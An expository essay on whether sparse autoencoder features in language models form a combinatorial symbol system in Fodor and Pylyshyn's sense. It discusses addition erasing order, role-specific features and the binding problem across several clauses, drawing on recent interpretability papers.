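# Whether sparse dictionary features have the combinatorial syntax that classical symbols require

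## What sparse features are, and what Fodor and Pylyshyn required of symbols

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal state of a larger one, such as a language model. The description is a short list of active features, each with a strength, drawn from a learned vocabulary that can contain millions of features. Many features have recognisable meanings, such as a famous bridge, a particular language, or the act of refusing a request. The list looks much like a set of symbols, and some researchers call the features symbols.

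In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn set a stricter standard in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued against the neural-network theories of mind of the time, objecting that a stock of meaningful items is not enough for thought. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three words and differ only in arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that symbols must also combine in a structured way. They must fill places in larger wholes, those wholes must be able to serve as parts of others, and the system's operations must depend on the structure of each whole.

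Whether sparse features meet this standard is open. Some researchers hold that a list of active features has no syntax. Others find the structure inside single features, or in the underlying activations where the autoencoder does not show it, or across word positions in a text. The answer matters for reading a model's state from its features, since a list such as "threaten, Alice, Bob" is of limited use if it doesn't show who threatened whom.

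### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts, self-attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Self-attention compares a position in the text with other positions and moves information between them. The MLP works on one position at a time, expanding the vector, applying a non-linear function to each number, and shrinking the result back to the original size.

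Each part adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. The running total at each position is the residual stream, which Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes as a continuous representation of a word that every layer modifies. In GPT-2, a small and much-studied model, the total is 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from this total, so any information the model has computed about the text and is about to use must be somewhere in these vectors.

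Reading the vectors number by number is uninformative, and the neurons inside the MLPs at first seemed hardly easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction in the space of possible vectors. The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. As Grindrod recounts, Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that subtracting a simple model's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

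A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model uses more directions than that to represent features, some must overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

### From a vector to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits that last fact. It takes a vector x from the model and looks for a way to write it as

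x ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here b is a constant vector, each vᵢ is a learned direction, and each aᵢ is the strength of feature i for this input. The number of directions, m, is much larger than the number of dimensions of x. The set of all features is the dictionary, and the features with strength above zero form the active set. Without b, which is the same for every input, the equation is x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

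The network's encoder computes each feature's strength by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a bias, and replacing any negative result with zero (the ReLU function). Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. During training, the autoencoder receives vectors from the language model, which stays fixed, and an optimiser adjusts the weights and directions to reduce both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and a penalty that grows with the strengths. The penalty makes the description sparse, which is also necessary for recovering the strengths. Recovering a long list of strengths from a much shorter vector has no unique solution in general, and Bricken and colleagues point out that the problem becomes solvable only when the list must be almost entirely zero.

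As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose x = (2.2, 1.6), every bias is zero, and the dictionary contains four directions in this two-dimensional space.

| Feature | Direction v | Encoder weights w | Weighted sum w · x | Strength a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1.5, 1) | −1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |

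The active set contains features 1 and 3, and the decoder returns 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which equals x. If feature 1 tends to be active on text about Texas and feature 3 on text about capital cities, an interpreter would read the vector as "Texas, strength 1; capital, strength 2".

The same vector also equals 2.2 times direction 1 plus 1.6 times direction 2. Those strengths sum to 3.8 instead of 3, so a penalty on the sum favours the decomposition into features 1 and 3. The encoder weights in the table work only because they suit this one vector. For the input (0, 1), they would activate features 2, 3 and 4 and rebuild roughly (0.27, 2.36), which is badly wrong. Training on a very large number of vectors reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

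Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion data points from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Work on the residual stream of full-sized models is now routine. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three Qwen3 models. For the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters, they used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active features at each token. At 80 out of 16,000, about one feature in two hundred is active. Their encoder has a learned threshold for each feature, below which the feature's strength is zero, and their penalty counts the active features instead of summing their strengths.

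### What the features stand for

Training produces features without names. Researchers name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by changing its strength inside the model and watching the output. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes both methods. Bricken and colleagues held that in a good decomposition, a feature should be active under conditions that make sense over varied data, and its effects on later computation should agree with the interpretation that those conditions suggest. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) add the working assumption that, since a feature is almost always inactive, inactivity is the default and only activity needs explaining.

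The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers pushed the model's residual stream in that feature's direction, the model talked only about the bridge and described itself as the bridge. *LangFIR* (2026), a method for finding features specific to a single language, cites earlier work on features for particular syntactic patterns and for recognizing named entities. Researchers also found features tied to refusal by recording which ones were active while a model declined to explain how to hack into a computer system. They could then use these features to steer models toward refusing.

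Features also take part in multi-step computation. Grindrod describes a study that used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to examine how a model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". The study traced the answer through a feature for capitals, a feature for states and then a feature for Texas, which together raise the probability of "Austin".

This is good evidence that features have content and that the content makes a difference. But Grindrod notes that visible steering takes a strength that the feature would not usually reach, and that it often breaks the model. Reconstructions also leave out part of the original vector. Grindrod and colleagues measured this loss by replacing the original vectors with rebuilt ones and checking how much worse the model then predicted text. Allowing more active features barely changed the share of variance that the autoencoder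 captured, but it generally improved the model's predictions, so the part that features miss can affect those predictions more than its size suggests. Some experimenters therefore keep that part. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes a feature by subtracting its contribution, aᵢvᵢ, from the original vector, which leaves the unexplained remainder in place. The remainder still complicates the question of syntax, because structure could be there and never appear in the active set.

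There is also no single correct dictionary. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrower ones. He and colleagues suspect that this effect, called feature splitting, makes their larger dictionaries less stable for attention outputs. Which items count as basic therefore depends partly on the dictionary size, which the experimenter chooses in advance.

In late 2026 a different doubt gained ground, that learned dictionaries are unnecessary because single neurons are already interpretable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, taking positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases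 they sampled. As they write in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. This contribution also has the form aᵢvᵢ, so the question of syntax arises for neurons as well as for dictionary features.

### Symbols and symbol systems

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "features" and "symbols" interchangeably for the items into which an autoencoder decomposes a vector. The word "symbols" emphasises that the items denote something. In that sense, any feature with a stable interpretation is a symbol.

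In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for this usage by separating theories that posit symbols from theories that posit symbol systems. They reserve the phrase "language of thought" for symbol systems. Their opponents were the Connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. Both sides agreed that mental states represent things. The Connectionists assigned meanings to nodes in a network, and the Classicists, as Fodor and Pylyshyn called their own side, assigned them to expressions of the sort that a computer stores in memory. The two sides disagreed about how the items that carry meaning relate to one another. Connectionists recognised one basic relation between nodes, a causal one in which activity in one node raises or lowers activity in another. Classicists also recognised structural relations, above all the relation between a constituent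 and the expression that contains it.

Two conditions define a Classical system. The first, combinatorial syntax and semantics, has three clauses:

- (a) There is a distinction between structurally atomic and structurally molecular representations.
- (b) Molecular representations have syntactic constituents, and these are themselves either molecular or atomic.
- (c) The content of a molecular representation is a function of the contents of its syntactic parts together with its constituent structure.

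An atomic representation has no parts that are themselves representations at the same level. In the sentence "John loves Mary", the word "Mary" is atomic and the whole sentence is molecular. Clause (b) lets molecular representations contain other molecular representations, which allows unlimited complexity. For example, "John loves Mary" can appear inside "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", and that sentence can appear inside a longer one. Under clause (c), the content of a molecular representation depends on the contents of its parts and on its constituent structure, which a vocabulary cannot supply. If content depended on the parts alone, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have to mean the same thing.

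The other condition is that processes be sensitive to structure. A Classical operation applies to every representation that fits a certain structural description and turns it into one that fits another. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is an operation that takes any representation of the form P&Q ("P and Q") and produces P. It turns "A&B" into "A", and "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)", where ∨ means "or", into "(A∨B∨C)". The operation doesn't depend on what A stands for or on how complicated the two halves are.

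For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a Classical system may run one operation at a time or many at once, with or without a central executive, and it need not contain explicit statements of the rules it follows. They also grant that it can run on a neural network, since a network can implement a Turing machine. So the fact that a transformer is a neural network doesn't settle whether it is Classical. That depends on how its meaningful states are organised, and for present purposes those states are the features.

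### Two machines that infer A from "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the contrast with two simple machines that both infer A from A&B. The Connectionist machine is a network of labelled nodes, with a path from node 1, labelled "A&B", to node 2, labelled "A". It draws the inference when node 1 becomes active and activity spreads along the path to node 2.

The Classical machine writes expressions such as "A", "B", "A&B" and "C&D" on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. For example, if "A&B" appears, it writes "A".

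An observer who saw only this one inference could not tell the machines apart. On the tape, though, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A" as a part, and the meaning of the whole depends in a uniform way on the meanings of its parts. Node 1 contains no part of node 2, and only a causal path connects them. The ampersand in node 1's label is there for human readers, and rewriting the label would not change what the network does.

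The machines differ in how they handle a new conjunction. If "C&D" is on the tape, the Classical machine writes "C", because its one operation already covers the case. The network needs a node for C&D, a node for C and a path between them, and the existing path from node 1 to node 2 doesn't help to provide these. A person or a learning procedure could add them, but would have to do so separately for each new conjunction.

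### Structure that does causal work

Fodor and Pylyshyn take their two conditions literally, as constraints on the physical make-up of the system rather than an observer's compact way of describing it. Symbol structures have to correspond to real physical structures in the brain, and the relation "part of" between a simple symbol and a complex one has to correspond to some physical relation between brain states. These physical counterparts also have to be the properties that cause the system to behave as it does. A system that holds structured expressions does not qualify if their structure has no effect on how it runs.

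Their tenth footnote describes what such a correspondence would look like. Let F be a mapping from expressions to physical states. For atomic symbols one simply specifies it: F[A] is this state, F[B] is that one. For complex expressions a list will not do, because the structure itself has to have a physical counterpart. So the mapping includes a rule. With R as a name for some physical relation between two states, the rule for "and" is

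F[P&Q] = R(F[P], F[Q])

For the expression "(A&B)&C" the rule applies twice. In the first step P is "A&B" and Q is "C", which gives R(F[A&B], F[C]). The second step expands the part that is still complex:

F[(A&B)&C] = R(R(F[A], F[B]), F[C])

The same physical relation R, or a functionally equivalent one, joins A to B and joins that pair to C. A mechanism that responds to R can therefore process conjunction at any depth of nesting, which is how form comes to have physical effects.

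Sparse features easily fit half of this scheme. The autoencoder's equation maps each atom to a physical state of the computer, since feature i, at a given strength, corresponds to the vector aᵢvᵢ in the residual stream. R still has to be found. Addition is the obvious candidate because the decoder combines its features by adding them, and the dispute over sparse features begins with whether addition can serve as R.

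The causal half of the demand is harder to assess than the steering experiments suggest. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, although they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. The experiments on the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and the refusal features go further by showing that individual features cause behaviour, but they don't test the effect of how features are arranged. An experiment on structure would have to keep the features fixed, change only their arrangement, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the new arrangement predicts.

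### Why the standard is so demanding

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from facts about thinkers and speakers, mainly from systematicity. Native speakers of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might be able to say one and not the other. The connection between the two abilities is expected if the sentences consist of the same parts in different places, but unexplained if the sentences are atoms. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument to thought, including thought in animals without language. It would be very odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn the reverse. Explaining systematicity by shared parts works only if "John", "loves" and "the girl" contribute roughly the same meaning to both sentences, a requirement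 that they call compositionality. Idioms such as "kicked the bucket" violate it because their meanings can't be worked out from their words.

Productivity is the older argument for combinatorial syntax. A speaker with finite means can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and building expressions recursively from parts makes this possible. Connectionists such as Rumelhart and McClelland objected that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited memory, and replied that people easily follow other recursive sentences, such as those in "This Is the House That Jack Built", where each new clause attaches to the one before it. Still, they were willing to leave productivity unsettled and rest their case on systematicity, which does not assume an unlimited capacity.

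### Five questions for sparse features

Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions concern minds, so applying them to a dictionary of features takes some work. The conditions break down into five questions, and the answers for a given set of features could differ from one question to the next.

1. Are there constituents? Clauses (a) and (b) call for representations that are parts of a larger representation. Being active at the same moment is not enough. If a model represents that John loves Mary, there should be something that stands for John, something that stands for the whole thought, and a relation that makes John's representation a part of it. How literally to take "part" is itself in dispute.

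2. Are the constituents bound to roles? In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved. Binding is whatever in the representation ties the filler to its role. A state in which John, Mary and loving are all active, with nothing to assign the two people to their places, has no binding. One reply is to use a single feature for "John as lover", an idea that Fodor and Pylyshyn already knew and rejected.

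3. Is order kept? "A&B" and "B&A" are true in the same circumstances, but they are different expressions, and the tape machine treats them differently. It writes "A" when it meets the one and "B" when it meets the other. If the representation did not preserve the order, the machine's rule would have nothing to select by.

4. Can structures nest? A whole has to be able to fill a place in a larger whole, as "John loves Mary" does in "Bill thinks that John loves Mary". In the notation of the footnote, the output of R must be a suitable input to R.

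5. Does processing depend on form? There should be operations in the model that apply to any content in a given structure, including contents that have never occurred in that structure before. This is the condition on processes together with the demand for physical causes. Evidence for it has to come from interventions on the model, since a researcher can often read off from a vector information that the model itself never uses.

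Order and roles are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because English marks roles largely by order. Latin marks them mostly by word endings and lets the order vary, so a representation could discard word order and still record who loves whom. Binding is also possible without nesting. A paper form with one box each for the agent, the action and the patient binds three fillers to three roles, but none of its boxes can hold a second completed form. An operation can respond to form only if the representation has the relevant structure, but a representation can have structure to which no operation in the model responds.

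## The case that a set of active features has no syntax

Suppose that addition is the physical relation R that joins two representations into a larger one, so that F[P&Q] = F[P] + F[Q]. Vectors have the same sum regardless of order or grouping, so "P&Q" gets the same code as "Q&P", and "(A&B)&C" gets the same code as "A&(B&C)". These expressions differ in form, but addition erases the differences before any later process could respond to them. The case against a syntax of sparse features starts with this loss, which occurs however well the autoencoder is trained.

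### What a sum of features leaves out

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, start from the usual equation, x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with few non-zero strengths and directions that are nearly perpendicular. They grant that this is a good way to represent an unordered set. Because the directions barely overlap, the inner product of x with vᵢ comes out close to aᵢ, so it is easy to find out which features the vector contains. Adding a "duck vector" to a "capybara vector" therefore works well for a scene with a duck and a capybara in it. It fails when the question is which animal is sitting on the other. A feature for the relation doesn't help:

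v(duck) + v(on) + v(capybara) = v(capybara) + v(on) + v(duck)

The extra feature records only that something is on something. A later layer that receives only this vector has to treat the two scenes alike, since a function can't return two outputs for one input.

The loss also spoils the explanation of systematicity. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) points out that this explanation requires the shared parts to stand in an explicit configuration. A sum of features uses the same parts for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but it gives both sentences the same code. Such a system could represent either proposition whenever it could represent the other, but it could not tell them apart.

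Under the theory most favourable to sparse features, a model's vector for a text holds no more information than the list of its features' strengths. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that the vector for a text x is exactly Az(x), where z(x) lists the strengths of the features and the columns of A are their directions. They also assume that the vector determines the list. Two texts with the same list therefore have the same vector, so the vector can't record any structure that the list leaves out. One of their examples is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". They suggest features for whether the text discusses tennis, mentions Djokovic, mentions Nadal, discusses a championship match, describes an event in England and describes a decisive victory. If the two players change places, every item on the list is still true.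 Peng and colleagues don't offer the list as complete, and a feature for "Djokovic won" could be on it. But then that one feature would carry the information about who beat whom, and the combination of the others would contribute nothing to it.

Better dictionaries would not remove the difficulty. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. This is good evidence for a stable set of atoms, and against the common view that features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. But clause (a) of Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition also requires molecules, and atoms do not form a molecule just by being active together. All of this assumes that the autoencoder lists the right features when several occur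 at once, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests.

### Why a subset is not a constituent

One reply is that the active set is the complex representation and its subsets are its constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew this proposal from the Connectionist literature, where the features had roles attached, as in "John-subject". Their objection also applies to features without roles. The set {John, loves, Mary} has the subsets {John} and {loves, Mary}, which correspond to the subject and predicate of the sentence. It also has the subsets {John, Mary} and {John, loves}, which correspond to no constituent. Set membership does not capture the distinction English grammar makes between "loves Mary" and "John … Mary".

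The distinction matters for inference. "John left and Mary stayed" entails its constituent "Mary stayed" but not "John stayed". Yet {Mary, stayed} and {John, stayed} are both subsets of {John, left, Mary, stayed}, so a process that inferred subsets from sets would make invalid inferences about as often as valid ones.

With three features, five of the seven non-empty subsets are constituents, counting the single words and the whole sentence. With 80 active features, the average that He and colleagues aimed for in some of their autoencoders, there are more than 10²⁴ subsets. A tree that joins 80 items two at a time has only 159 constituents, and nothing in the active set indicates which subsets they are.

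### Why a defining feature is not a part

Some Connectionists proposed that a concept such as CUP is spread over many smaller features, among them "has a handle". According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, calling "has a handle" a constituent of CUP confuses a relation of meaning with a relation of part to whole. "Has a handle" is related to CUP by meaning, because roughly whatever is a cup has a handle, while "Mary" is literally a part of "John loves Mary". The phrase "is an unmarried man" gives the meaning of "is a bachelor" without occurring inside it, and a language in which every symbol is atomic could still contain definitions.

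Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) provide a modern case in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They took a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 and trained a second, smaller autoencoder on its directions. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Some of these are facts about Einstein, some are associations, and one concerns the spelling of his name, but none fills a place in a structure. Replacing "Mary" with "Sue" in "John loves Mary" gives a thought of the same form about Sue, but it is unclear what thought, if any, results from replacing "Germany" with "France" in the Einstein list.

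Still, the vector case helps the defender in a way that CUP did not, because the "scientist" direction really is one of the terms whose sum approximates the Einstein direction. Leask and colleagues conclude that many features in large dictionaries are compositions of simpler ones. But this parthood is weaker than it seems, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, and their decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. More importantly, the parts are again joined by addition, so they are as unordered in the Einstein direction as features are in the active set.

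The lack of order is harmless when the features describe a single thing. A famous German scientist is the same person whichever property comes first. With two things, the lack of order can make the description ambiguous. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary dictionary that has three features for colours and three for shapes. It describes any single coloured shape correctly, but a blue square next to a red circle would activate the same four features (blue, square, red and circle) as a red square next to a blue circle.

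### Why a label's structure is not the feature's

In the same illustration, a larger dictionary has nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The adjective and noun are parts of that label, not of the feature, so the feature only looks complex. The same was true of the node labelled "A&B" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's Connectionist machine.

A sparse feature's label has even less to do with how the network works than a Connectionist node's label does. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede in a footnote that labels can be part of a Connectionist network's history, since its designers may wire it to respect the relations that the labels express. A sparse feature gets its label only after training. Leask and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-4o-mini, a list of texts that activated a feature to varying degrees and asked it to explain what the feature responds to. The explanation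 has the grammar of English because GPT-4o-mini writes English. A terser model might have produced a one-word explanation of the same feature.

The procedure also deals with one feature at a time. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that much work with sparse autoencoders assumes each feature is interpretable in isolation. A researcher who assumes this will collect a vocabulary of features but have no occasion to notice how two active features are related.

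A feature can still have a complex content. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish the complexity of a content from the complexity of whatever represents it. Both sides could accept that thinking P&Q includes thinking P and still dispute whether the mental representation has parts.

### Concepts without propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses the same gap with a practical aim. He wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's attitudes towards propositions. Propositions, unlike concepts such as "bridge", can be true or false. An entry might be that the system believes the Golden Gate Bridge is large, or that it has the goal of winning a game of chess.

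Chalmers considers sparse autoencoders a promising tool for logging concepts, but much less suited to logging propositions. They produce an open-ended list of concepts without anyone having to specify in advance what to look for. But if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A feature for negation would distinguish these, but not "Kill the humans, not the dogs" from "Kill the dogs, not the humans". Even identifying the proposition would not reveal the system's attitude toward it, and a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

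Chalmers allows that some features may represent propositions and so be true or false, unlike a feature for a bridge. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seems to encode that some code is unsafe, and another feature might stand for "It is sunny". But Chalmers thinks it is out of the question that every proposition has its own feature, so a model must have some way to combine its representations of "Australia" and "hot" into "Australia is hot". The label argument applies even to propositional features, because one that means "this code is unsafe" could still be atomic, with no part that means "code" or "unsafe". A dictionary of such features would let researchers log some propositions, but the features would still have no syntax.

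Chalmers suggests adding binding probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one kind of information from a model's activations. In the work he cites, by Feng and colleagues, one probe picks out names and another picks out countries. A binding probe then determines which name belongs with which country, producing a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Chalmers proposes using a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts and a binding probe to find the connections between them. He thereby accepts that the feature list lacks syntax, since the connections come from a second instrument. But his proposal counts against drawing the same conclusion about the model, because a binding probe can only work if the activations contain the connections. Chalmers also denies that a system needs a language of thought to have propositional attitudes. His complaint is about what sparse autoencoders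 deliver, so it is narrower than Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

### Three assumptions behind the argument

The argument is sound for an unordered set of role-free features, each present or absent, in a single vector, but it is false as a claim about neural networks in general. Zhang and McCoy (*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, 2026) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six items. Each network had to compress the whole sequence into one vector before producing any output. If that vector were only what Zhang and McCoy call a "bag-of-numbers", it would be the same for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, and the network could not reverse both. All the networks reached perfect accuracy, so their vectors must depend on the order of the items.

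Opponents of this argument reject at least one of its assumptions. Some argue that features can encode roles, so a model can have one feature for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath. Others argue that the relation does not have to be in one vector, because a transformer keeps a vector for every token and can store the connection between them. The second objection does not apply to the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, because those models end with one vector for the whole text.

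The remaining assumption is that only the presence of a feature matters. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks for which this is false. The researchers trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, then tried to change one remembered token by editing the network's state. In the smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position almost never worked. Edits that added the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled according to position, worked 83% and 87% of the time. These networks recorded a token's position mainly by the size of its contribution to the state.

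A simplified version shows how this escapes the argument. Let the first item have strength 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01.

| Sequence | Strength of "2" | Strength of "1" | Strength of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2, 7, 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The same features are active in both rows, but the two sums are different vectors because the features have different strengths. Addition is commutative, so the order of the terms has no effect. A researcher who looked only at which features were active would miss the order of the items, and so would one who read the strengths as degrees of emphasis. An autoencoder that sets weak features to zero might delete the last item.

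It is uncertain how far this matters for language models. The larger networks that Csordás and colleagues trained, with 512 and 1,024 units, had a separate subspace for each position, and a transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one vector. Real words also complicate the scheme. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studied a recurrent network that repeats English words, and so has to distinguish "gum" from "mug", which have the same three sounds. The contribution of a sound shrank at later positions, as in the earlier work, but its direction also rotated. Edits that combined shrinking with rotation put the new sound in the right place more reliably than edits based on size alone. For a sparse autoencoder, a direction that has rotated far enough is a different feature, so a dictionary for such a network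 could end up with several features for the same sound, each tied to a position in the word.

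## The case that features with roles built in are enough

A dictionary with separate features for "m at the start" and "m at the end" can distinguish "mug" from "gum". The same method works for sentences. Suppose the dictionary contains "John as subject" and "Mary as object" instead of plain "John" and "Mary". Then "John loves Mary" activates {John as subject, loves, Mary as object}, "Mary loves John" activates {Mary as subject, loves, John as object}, and the two sets share only "loves". Addition ignores order, but that no longer matters because each feature already includes the role.

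The idea goes back to Geoffrey Hinton, a leading Connectionist. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote a 1987 paper in which he proposed "role-specific descriptors that represent the conjunction of an identity and a role". They doubted that such a sketchy proposal deserved detailed discussion, but they explained their objections because it kept coming up in the Connectionist literature.

### The price of one clause

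The scheme is cheap for single clauses. Take a language with 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, in which every clause has the form noun, verb, noun. Each noun needs one feature as subject and one as object, and each verb needs one feature:

10,000 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 21,000 features

A separate feature for every clause would require

10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10¹¹ features

The vocabulary stays small because its features are reused. "John as subject", for example, takes part in ten million different clauses. A vocabulary of 21,000 is also small by current standards. Autoencoders typically learn hundreds of thousands to millions of features, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, and the one that learned the Golden Gate Bridge feature from Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. Dictionaries of this size can easily hold a few versions of every noun, one for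 each role.

### Context-specific features

Learned dictionaries contain many features that combine an item with its surroundings. In an early example, a 2023 dictionary from Bricken and colleagues, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the same dictionary has one feature for prepositions in scientific and statistical writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions.

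Bricken and colleagues had not expected this and considered two explanations. One is that the autoencoder creates the combinations. A single feature for "the, in physics" gives a sparser description than two features, one for "the" and one for physics, so the sparsity penalty may favour it even if the model represents the two separately.

The other explanation is that the model itself benefits from combining a word with its context. In a one-layer model, the effects of active features on the scores of possible next words roughly add up. Suppose a "the" feature adds 2 points to every noun and a physics feature adds 2 points to every physics word. After "the" in a physics text, "spacetime" gets 4 points, but "hat" and "relativistically" each get 2. A single feature for "the, in physics" could give 4 points to "spacetime" and none to the other two. Bricken and colleagues thought this explanation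 was probably partly right. If so, features that combine a word with its context are part of the model, not just artefacts of the dictionary.

However, physics is a topic, not a role. All the words in a physics paper share a topic, but the two names in the three-word sentence "John loves Mary" have different roles. Context-specific features show that dictionaries can contain combinations, but not that they contain the combinations with roles that this proposal needs.

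### Features for grammatical roles

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes features that look much closer to "John as object". It uses a standard test in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The experimenters trained a small autoencoder with 1,024 features on residual-stream vectors from the last position of 2,000 such prompts. For each of 16 names, they compared every feature's average strength when the name was the indirect object with its average strength when the name was the subject. Every name had at least one feature whose two averages differed by 28 units or more.

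Such a feature could equally mean "Mary as indirect object" or "the next word is Mary". The difference in averages fits both readings because the vectors come from the position where the model is about to produce the indirect object.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* gives causal evidence for a more modest kind of role-specific feature. It examines how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. One feature is strong when the subject of the main clause is plural, and another follows the number of the noun in an embedded clause. The two can conflict. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular because it belongs to "the mother", but the feature for a plural main subject is still active and favours a plural verb. Removing this feature from the last position increased the model's preference for singular verbs. So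 the feature affects the model's choice of verb, and its content is roughly "plural, as main subject".

These features cover only one property, number, in two roles. In the same study, the features that marked nouns themselves as plural were largely the same in every type of sentence tested, whether the noun was the subject of the main clause or of an embedded one. In this case, role-specific features appear alongside general ones.

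Zhang and McCoy looked for combinations of whole words and roles, such as "actor" in subject position. They scored a feature by how reliably it was stronger on sentences with the combination than on sentences without it. Ordinary autoencoders scored lower than ones trained with the combinations as targets, as one would expect, since ordinary training does not specify which features to learn. But this means that a standard dictionary can miss role-specific features even if they would describe the model well.

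### Two clauses in one set

Suppose that a dictionary does contain all 21,000 features. Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection is that the scheme fails as soon as one set has to describe two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates six features: John as subject, Bill as subject, loves, hates, Mary as object and Sally as object. Exactly the same six features describe four different situations:

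- John loves Mary, and Bill hates Sally.
- John loves Sally, and Bill hates Mary.
- Bill loves Mary, and John hates Sally.
- Bill loves Sally, and John hates Mary.

The feature "Mary as object" indicates that somebody does something to Mary, but not whether they love or hate her. Mary is the object of a particular clause, and the feature doesn't indicate which one.

The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of clauses. If k clauses each have a different verb, subject and object, the subjects can be assigned to the verbs in k! ways, and the objects can be assigned independently in k! ways. One active set therefore has (k!)² readings, which is 4 for two clauses, 36 for three and 576 for four.

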